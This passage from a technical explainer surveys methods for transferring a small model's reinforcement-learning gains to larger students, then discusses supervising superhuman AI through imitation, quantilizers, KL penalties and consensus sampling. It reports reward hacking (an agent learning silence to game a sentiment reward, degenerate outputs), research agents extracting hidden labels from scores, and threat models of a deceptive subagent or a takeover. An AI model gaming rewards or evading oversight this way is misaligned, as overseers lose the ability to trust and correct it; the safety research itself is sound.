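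The best policy $\pi^*$ is therefore the student's starting policy, reweighted by what changed in the small model. If the student starts as the small model's earlier checkpoint, $\pi^*$ is the extrapolated target from before, with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$, and it equals the teacher at $\alpha = 1$. With any other student, $\pi^*$ might not equal the teacher at any $\alpha$.

Suppose each problem has one correct and one wrong response:

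| Policy | Odds of the correct response | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.25 | 20% |
| Small model after training | 1 | 50% |
| Student at start | 4 | 80% |
| Target of ordinary distillation | 1 | 50% |
| Direct-OPD target, $\alpha = 2$ | 8 | 89% |
| Direct-OPD target, $\alpha = 1$ | 16 | 94% |

Training multiplied the small model's odds by 4, so the target multiplies the student's odds by $4^{1/\alpha}$. That factor is above 1 for every positive $\alpha$, so the target never falls to the small model's 50%.

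A teacher's earlier checkpoint can also be a better baseline than the student. Suppose the student writes a wrong step to which it gives a probability of 0.2% and the teacher gives 1%. Ordinary distillation rewards the step with $\log 5$, although the teacher also gives it a low probability. If the teacher's earlier checkpoint gave the step 5%, the log-ratio between the teacher and that checkpoint penalizes it by the same amount. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in deliberately wrong solutions to three simple questions, using a teacher larger than the student.

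The log-ratio matches the small model's own reward only if that model reached the optimum of KL-penalized training. Feng and colleagues used no KL penalty when they trained small models themselves, so those log-ratios needn't be proportional to the reward.

### Students that already beat the teacher

Feng and colleagues used two small models, JustRL and QuestA, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised JustRL's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 24.0% to 37.5% on the 2025 one. QuestA's score had risen from 61.8% to 72.5% in 2024's competition and from 49.5% to 62.3% in 2025's.

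| Small model | Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| QuestA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B outscored JustRL before training, and both still improved. Ordinary distillation from JustRL lowered R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to about 50% on the 2024 competition, close to JustRL's own score, as the cap argument predicts. The QuestA results are a weaker test because QuestA outscored both of its students before and after training.

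The method can also save computation. Training R1-Distill-7B directly for 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 processors. The same number of steps on a 1.5B model took about 160 hours, and the transfer added four hours on eight processors. The students trained by transfer scored higher on the 2025 competition than the directly trained model did after a comparable time, except when the transfer used the earliest small-model checkpoint.

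Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with a stricter test in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*. They chose checkpoints using the 2024 and 2025 AIME, then measured accuracy on 93 problems from newer competitions.

| Student | Score before | Gain from JustRL | Gain from QuestA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
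| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The gains are smaller on new problems. With JustRL, Qwen3-4B improved by 5.0 points on the problems used to choose its checkpoint but by only 1.5 on the new ones. The strongest student gained the least, 1.1 points, which is one extra problem out of 93. So a weak model's improvement can help a stronger student, but these results suggest that the benefit shrinks as the student's lead grows.

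### A teacher built around the student

Before researchers trained larger models on small models' changes, they used those changes to guide larger models' output without changing the larger models' parameters. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) traces the idea to DExperts, a 2021 method that steered a language model's output using the difference between an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning then added the change from a small model's fine-tuning to a larger model's token scores during generation. Weak-to-strong search, another 2024 method, used a small model's log-ratio to choose between possible continuations. Weak-to-strong preference optimization later used a small model's log-ratio to train a larger one.

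Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, turn the steered model into a teacher. Their method, W2S-OPD, works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. At each position, the proxy teacher's logits are

$$z_{\text{student}} + a\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}),$$

where $z_{\text{student}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so with $a = 1/\alpha$ this is the Direct-OPD target applied one token at a time. The student then learns to match the proxy teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation.

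Besides contrasting a model before and after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues contrasted a 4B model with a 0.6B model, and a 4B model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong one. The student in each case was Qwen3-8B, answering without long reasoning.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student at start | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B teacher after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
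| Student, ordinary distillation from that teacher | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, before/after contrast | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Student, large/small contrast | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Student, correct/wrong hint contrast | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The student trained with the before/after contrast outscored its teacher in mathematics but not in programming. The teacher was smaller than the student but had a much higher mathematics score, so this tests transfer from a smaller model rather than from a less capable one. The other two contrasts come closer to testing transfer from a less capable model, because both the 4B and 0.6B models scored below the student. Their gains were much smaller, but the six-point gain from the large/small contrast is notable because that contrast required no answers and no further training of either model.

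Training on mathematics also raised the student's score on a set of difficult science questions from 38.9% to 56.5%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary distillation. Its score on an instruction-following test rose by 0.7 points, but fell by 0.4 points with ordinary distillation.

### Keeping only changes that last

Comparing the small model's first and last checkpoints doesn't show how it changed in between. If reinforcement learning raises a token's log-probability by 2 relative to its alternative and then lowers it by 1, the overall change is +1, the same as if it had risen by 0.5 in each half of training. In *Waypoint-OPD*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trust the steady change more. They save a checkpoint from the middle of the small model's training and compare the early and late changes over the student's 16 most likely next tokens. The student receives the full log-ratio reward at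 that position if the changes point the same way, a smaller reward if they partly agree, and none if they oppose each other.

The small model was a 4B Qwen model that averaged 56.1% on seven sets of mathematics problems after its training.

| Student | At start | Ordinary distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
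| Qwen3-30B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

In programming, Waypoint-OPD also beat Direct-OPD with every student, by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and the two larger students trained with it scored about two points higher than the teacher.

With the 8B student, giving every position full weight lowered the mathematics average from 56.1 to 53.5, and randomly reassigning the weights to other positions lowered it to 51.2. The benefit therefore depends on which of the small model's changes the method keeps, not just on weakening the reward. The results also mean that some of those changes were unhelpful or harmful for the student.

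### Rescaling the student's own updates

Direct-OPD, W2S-OPD and Waypoint-OPD all build the student's goal out of the small model's change. On-Policy Reverse Distillation, from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, uses the change only to adjust how fast the student learns. (Its acronym, OPRD, is also that of On-Policy Representation Distillation, from *OPRD* (2026), which trains a student to match its teacher's hidden states.)

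The student practises on problems with an outcome reward. A verifier, the program that checks its answers, determines an update $g$ to its logits at each position. Let $d$ be the direction in which training moved the small model's logits there, scaled to length 1. The method replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the amplification, 0.5 by default. If $g = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the new update is $(4.5, 4)$. The part along the small model's direction grows by half and the rest stays the same. If $g$ is zero, so is $\tilde g$, and the reverse also holds. The small model therefore can't pull the student toward itself once the verifier's reward has nothing left to teach, and its policy is never the optimum unless it is also an optimum for the verifier.

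Reversing $d$ to $(-1, 0)$ gives the same update. The method treats the two cases differently only early in training, when it amplifies updates that agree with the small model's change and gradually starts amplifying those that oppose it. After that, the small model's change determines which choices to emphasize, and the verifier alone determines which way to move them.

In the next table, every trained student's results are averages over five checkpoints, so they reflect both how fast the student learned and how good it became.

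| Task | Student at start | Small teacher | Outcome reward | Distillation | Both | Reverse Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Programming | 27.7 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 54.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |

In mathematics and logic, ordinary distillation improved quickly, then levelled off near the teacher's performance. Training on the outcome reward alone was slower but kept improving. Reverse Distillation at first improved about as quickly as ordinary distillation, then surpassed the teacher. In visual tool use, Reverse Distillation's average was just below the teacher's, but its final checkpoint beat the teacher on all four kinds of task. In one test, a small model that solved 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped its student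 reach about 88%.

Park and colleagues also compared the methods directly on a mathematics competition and two kinds of logic puzzle. The teachers averaged 44.0, ordinary distillation 45.7, Direct-OPD 37.8, W2S-OPD 49.2 and Reverse Distillation 60.8. Direct-OPD's poor result conflicts with Hou and colleagues' tests, where it beat ordinary distillation every time. Park and colleagues used the original papers' settings, which may not have suited these tasks, since Feng and colleagues had found that the best $\alpha$ varies between pairs of models. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD have the same kind of target, which also suggests that the gap between them comes from the strength of the change and the details of training.

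### Does the change point the right way?

As with scaled-up rewards, the log-ratio helps only if the *student's* better responses tend to have higher log-ratios. During training, the small model's changes were tested on its own responses, which may be quite different from the student's.

Suppose a problem can be solved by a fast method that the student usually carries out correctly and the small model usually gets wrong. Reinforcement learning will teach the small model to avoid the method, perhaps reducing its use from 30% of attempts to 10%, which improves the small model. But if the student uses the method 90% of the time, the Direct-OPD target at $\alpha = 1$ uses it only 70% of the time, and the student gets worse. With Reverse Distillation, the verifier would keep rewarding the method, and the student would eventually learn to use it more.

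The log-ratio is also unreliable when the student writes something that neither version of the small model would have written. In their work on steering, Yang and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of one in a billion before training and one in a million after. The ratio is 1,000, although both models give the token a negligible probability. If the student gives it a probability of 0.1%, the target at $\alpha = 1$ could give it about 50%.

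Yang and colleagues tested the target by sampling from it with frozen models, so training errors could not affect the results. The student had 4B parameters and the small teacher had 1.7B. In mathematics, the steered student beat both the unsteered student and the teacher. In programming, it beat the teacher only after they stopped the method from promoting tokens that both small models considered very unlikely. This is good evidence that the small model's change contains useful information and that the raw log-ratio can obscure it.

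Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much the small model's behaviour changed at each position. Training only on the 10% of positions where behaviour changed most beat Direct-OPD in seven of eight settings and tied in the other, with an average gain of 0.95 points. Training only on the positions where it changed least made the student worse than it was at the start, and training eventually collapsed.

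Long responses seem to make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues normally trained students on only the first 2,000 tokens of each response. When they used 6,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B moved further in the direction of the small model's change, but its average competition score after 40 steps was 45.6%, compared with 48.8% at 2,000 tokens. They suggest that later parts of a long response are less familiar to the small models, so the log-ratio there is large but unreliable. They also found that a higher log-ratio reward sometimes coincided with lower accuracy.

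Sometimes the small model's training changes something irrelevant along with its reasoning. In a puzzle called Color Cube, reinforcement learning made a small model's answers much shorter. Reverse Distillation also shortened the student's answers, and the student stalled at 52.5%, below the score from training on the outcome reward alone. When Park and colleagues measured the small model's change from step 30, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%. The verifier didn't prevent the problem because shorter answers earned more reward early on.

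A weak model's help can also fail when it comes as text. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7B model and a frozen 4B model take turns writing a chain of reasoning. The 4B model solved 96.9% of mathematics problems alone, 93.0% with an untrained partner, 89.8% with a partner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.1% with a partner trained specifically to help another model. Each score covers 128 problems with one attempt at each, so the smaller differences could be luck. The result shows that training can make a weak model better at solving problems alone without making it more useful to a stronger one, though it doesn't test log-ratios.

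Here too, the student may already have had much of the ability. W2S-OPD raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.1% to 68.9%. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same model started at 77.3%, presumably while reasoning at length, and gained almost nothing from Direct-OPD on new problems.

### Where the information comes from

The methods differ in whether anything checks the student's answers during the transfer:

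| Method | What the student learns from | Checks answers during transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | The small model's log-ratio | No |
| Waypoint-OPD | The log-ratio where early and late changes agree | No |
| W2S-OPD | A proxy teacher built from a contrast | No, but the hint version needs correct solutions |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | The student's own outcome reward, rescaled | Yes |

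Yang and colleagues' steering doesn't need a verifier either, but the training method they built from it trains the student only on steered responses that pass one.

With a verifier, a student can find improvements that the small model never made, but only if the student sometimes succeeds. When a 1.7B student started out giving mostly invalid answers to a set of logic puzzles, all its attempts at a puzzle usually got the same reward, which left no update to rescale. Reverse Distillation stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation from a larger teacher reached 40.5%.

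When methods without a verifier use a before/after contrast, their information comes indirectly from an outcome reward, as it does in ExOPD. Developers can obtain that information once, by training a small model, and then reuse it, but they also reuse any flaws in the reward. Yang and colleagues found that late in training on instruction following, their small model scored higher while its responses became short and degenerate, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint. A student trained on the log-ratio from the later checkpoint would be rewarded for the same degeneration, and checking its answers with the same verifier might not catch it.

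## What follows for supervising systems more capable than people?

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a student had overtaken its teacher. People supervising a system more capable than themselves may not be able to. Most of the ways past the cap still exist in that situation, but they depend on conditions that people can no longer check.

| Way past the cap | What it depends on | When people can't judge the results |
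|---|---|---|
| Pooling or sharpening people's answers | Correct answers being more common than any single mistake | Available, but may amplify shared misconceptions |
| Stopping distillation at its peak | Measuring success during training | Unavailable |
| Learning from rankings | People who can tell better behaviour from worse | Unavailable beyond their judgement |
| Scaling a log-ratio reward | A model from before and after training, and a good $\lambda$ | Available, but nobody knows which $\lambda$ is good |
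| Training on weak labels | A student that already knows much of the task | Available, but nobody can measure the gain |
| Transferring a small model's improvement | An improvement that also suits the larger model | Available, but nobody can measure the gain |

Unlike a teacher model, a person also can't report how likely they would have been to write each token of a student's answer, and has no saved copy from before they learned a skill. A log-ratio reward based on human judgement therefore has to compare a model before and after training on people's approval.

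### The missing answer key

Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1.25$ by comparing scores on mathematics competitions, and Zhong and colleagues found the peak of each distillation run by measuring success on test tasks. Li and colleagues judged RIDE by its accuracy on competition problems. In Wen and colleagues' automated weak-to-strong study, a server compared the agents' predictions with hidden labels, and the agents built on whatever scored well. Without an answer key, a developer could try the same settings and methods but would have no direct way to choose between them.

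Wen and colleagues call problems like theirs "outcome-gradable" and say that most alignment research today isn't. They hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would also help with problems that nobody can grade. Their production test is a reason for caution, because the gain was within the noise. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to develop them.

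Some fields have a way to check answers that doesn't rely on human judgement. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so developers could use it to reward a model for a proof that no person would have found. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof. Developers in such fields don't need a human target, so the cap doesn't apply. No such checker exists for whether a long-term research plan is safe or a piece of advice is wise.

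### Imitation as a safety bound

The cap can also be an advantage, because a system that behaves like a person won't do things that no person would do. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. It wouldn't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. This rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way.

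*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a similar argument about human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first rule from examples of competent people. They reply that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to be sure of success. Another objection is that the imitator could contain a subagent that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They reply that such a subagent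 would contribute nothing to the imitation except approving it, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They acknowledge that this last step isn't conclusive.

Christiano nevertheless thinks the copycat is seriously flawed, because machines can't copy everything people do. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. If it always fails, its reverse KL from the person is $\log(1/0.05) = 3.0$. If it ever stacks the blocks, its reverse KL is infinite, because the person never stacks them that slowly. Minimizing reverse KL therefore makes the robot fail every time. Being unable to copy the person hurts the robot, whereas a strong student benefited from being unable to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

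Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person help the machine by acting in a way that is easy to imitate. An evaluator tries to tell the person's attempts from the machine's. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to pass for the machine but must always complete the task. In the block example, the person would stack slowly so that the robot could match them. Neither player is rewarded for results in the outside world, which should make carefully planned catastrophes less likely. But the machine learns only what both players can do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart, which may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine doesn't learn to move at all.

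### Quantilizers

A quantilizer allows some optimization while limiting how far behaviour can move from a trusted source. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which summarizes it in *New paper* (2015). A 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by their estimated value and picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A 1-quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as the number approaches 0, the quantilizer gets closer to always picking the action with the highest estimate.

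If $P(a)$ is the base distribution's probability for action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's, then $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$, where $q$ is the fraction it picks from. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore cause at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if the value estimates don't account for that harm. Scaling a log-ratio reward provides no such guarantee. In the earlier example, $\lambda = 3$ made rigged programs 38 times as common as in the teacher's output, and a higher ratio would have made them even more common.

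The same inequality limits the benefit. If people find a solution once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. Its average result can be far better than a person's, but it never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution. One reason is that the factors multiply, so a system that separately picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. The post *when to use quantilization* adds that teachers may forget to penalize some failures in the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the reward ignores a mistake that people often make, the bound gives little protection, because ten times a common harm can be a lot of harm.

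### When staying close to an imitator isn't enough

Developers usually limit drift with a KL penalty rather than a quantilizer. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty can fail when the reference model only imitates the people we trust.

The first problem is that an agent's KL divergence from people can be large even when the agent diverges little from the imitator and the imitator diverges little from people. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time because it can't be sure that they wouldn't. KL(people ‖ imitator) is only about 0.01. If an agent also presses the button 1% of the time, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite.

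Their main argument has four steps:

1. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that they would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, since "do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple rule.
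4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation.

The proof uses an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people act, with more weight on shorter ones. Each hypothesis has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour until some new event, and reward-maximizing behaviour afterwards. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the hypotheses with a switch keep at least $2^{-20}$ of the total weight, about one millionth. An agent can then adopt the reward-maximizing behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most $20 \log 2 \approx 14$ nats, however long it acts.

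More data about people barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues expect near-maximal reward to be dangerous in many settings, because a capable agent might get that reward by taking control of how people assign it.

One experiment tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent also started from Mixtral, and its total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited by design to less than 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored its empty replies as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the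 KL divergence came from the first few turns, and staying silent after that added little.

With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction but was less successful. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its KL from Mixtral suggested. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time over the 10-nat agent's and 89% of the time over the 20-nat agent's.

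This experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple, non-human behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test the third step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an unrealistic learning algorithm and that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

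These results are consistent with the argument that imitation is safe. The imitator rarely behaves strangely when it simply acts, so copying people at $\lambda = 1$ may be safe even though the same imitator is a poor anchor for a system that searches for high reward.

### Replies and repairs

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) partly defends the KL penalty. It models the measured reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, then relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet be no better than that model.

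Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that fooled one of the models. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would have been only about 0.02 higher. Kwa and colleagues still warn that reward errors in practice probably aren't independent of the true value. They suggest bounding rewards to prevent the failure they describe, but this wouldn't prevent the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where rewards are already bounded.

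Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives action A 90% and action B 10%, and another gives A 60% and B 40%. The imitator then gives A 60% and B 10%, and requests help from a person the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the set includes the correct model, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so a KL limit relative to this imitator also holds relative to the person. The need for help shrinks over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

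Developers can also make the reward cautious instead of the policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained on a pessimistic one did better without it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly penalizes responses whose reward is uncertain when a system picks the best of many samples. This approach lets a model move far from human behaviour where the reward is reliable, but it gives up the protection of imitation and depends on identifying where the reward model might be wrong.

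### The cost of keeping the cap

The argument against relying on the cap is that people will want systems that can do more. Christiano notes that robots already perform tasks that would be very difficult for a person using the same controls. If one developer keeps its system close to human behaviour and another trains on outcome rewards, customers may choose the more capable system. The first developer's caution would then protect only its own users, unless its system can compete or rules apply to both developers.

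Christiano suggests raising the target by having the AI imitate a person who works with AI assistants. An AI trained on that person's work could then assist someone else, whose work would train the next AI. Each round can produce an AI more capable than an unaided person, but it also weakens the original assurance, since the target's behaviour depends more and more on the assistants. Cohen and colleagues describe their cautious approach only as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and offer no plan for reaching the highest level.

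### What extrapolation carries along

Scaling a log-ratio reward avoids the cap without new judgements from people, but it also amplifies their mistakes. In the earlier example, training raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and $\lambda = 2$ raised it to 94%. Suppose those were questions where people can recognize a correct answer. On questions where a plausible wrong answer convinces people more often than the correct one, training on their approval might lower accuracy from 50% to 30%, and $\lambda = 2$ would then lower it to 16%. A test limited to questions people can judge would show only the large improvement.

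A reward model trained on human preferences can fail in a related way if people use it outside its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), using three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They followed the same procedure as Burns and colleagues to train a small reward model, the supervisor, and a larger student on one dataset. They then tested both models on that dataset and, without further training, on the other two in its category. The supervisors had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion.

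The table shows how often Llama models agreed with each dataset's own preference labels. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, weak HelpSteer3 labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Same, with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
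| Strong model, original labels from the dataset tested | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

Averaged over all datasets and both model families, students trained on weak labels were 1.0 point below a strong model trained on the original labels when tested on the dataset they were trained on, and 6.4 points below when tested on the others. Most of the 6.4-point gap came from the change of dataset, because a strong model trained on another dataset's original labels was still 5.2 points below. Weak supervision added the other 1.2 points.

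Students still beat their weak supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. But a student can beat its supervisor and still do little better than guessing, as on Anthropic Helpful. This should worry anyone who trains a reward model on tasks people can judge and then uses it on tasks they can't.

Le and colleagues reduced the loss by penalizing students whose hidden states drifted far from those of the pretrained model. This cut the average gap on unfamiliar datasets to 5.5 points, of which weak labels accounted for only 0.2. Anchoring didn't always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%, but the strong model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the supervisor, at 58.4%.

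Some of the gap may reflect disagreement between datasets about what is good rather than a failure to learn it. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, while Anthropic Helpful's come from people choosing between two responses. The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues also didn't use these reward models for reinforcement learning, which would push a policy toward responses that the reward models overrate.

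### Measuring progress without ground truth

A supervisor who can't check answers can still measure whether independent judges agree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses agreement to decide which outputs to release. Its algorithm draws a candidate response from one of $k$ models and computes the probability that each model gives it. The chance of accepting the response is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. With three models and $s = 2$, a response is always accepted if all three give it the same probability. If one gives it 10% and the others 0.1%, it is accepted only about 3% of the time. After a fixed number of rejections, the system gives no answer.

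This makes the risk depend on the safest $s$ models, without anyone needing to know which ones they are. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) notes that the method assumes more safe models than unsafe ones, and adds a way to detect and exclude models that are unsafe for a particular task. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models make the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models do so more often.

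A single model's consistency is another measure. One method in Wen and colleagues' study adjusted the student to make its preferences confident and keep them the same when the two responses swapped places. It reached a PGR of 0.93, although it also used weak labels earlier in training. The agents still needed hidden labels to find out that the method worked, because a model can be consistently wrong.

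Tests with hidden answers can help a supervisor choose a method before using it where no answers exist. Le and colleagues chose their anchoring strength on HelpSteer3 and kept it for every other dataset. In follow-up tests on three combinations of model and training data, that strength was the best or joint best of three every time. This is encouraging, but all of these were preference datasets with labels, and a task that people can't judge may differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

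Supervisors also have to keep hidden answers from leaking through scores. Wen and colleagues' agents extracted information from their scores, and only a very strict cap on submissions stopped this, such as about ten across hundreds of hours of research. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

A third approach is to help the supervisor judge. Wen and colleagues tried training the strong model to write critiques for the weak one, but none of their four hand-tuned methods exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Le and colleagues tested SEAM, in which the strong model writes explanations and the weak one uses them to choose the labels. On their own dataset, students trained on SEAM labels scored 8.7 points below the strong model trained on the original labels, while students trained on ordinary weak labels scored 1.0 point below it. The judge in both studies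 was a small language model, and people may benefit more from explanations or be more easily misled by them. A developer could test this by having people judge problems whose answers are hidden from them, with and without the AI's help, and comparing their accuracy.
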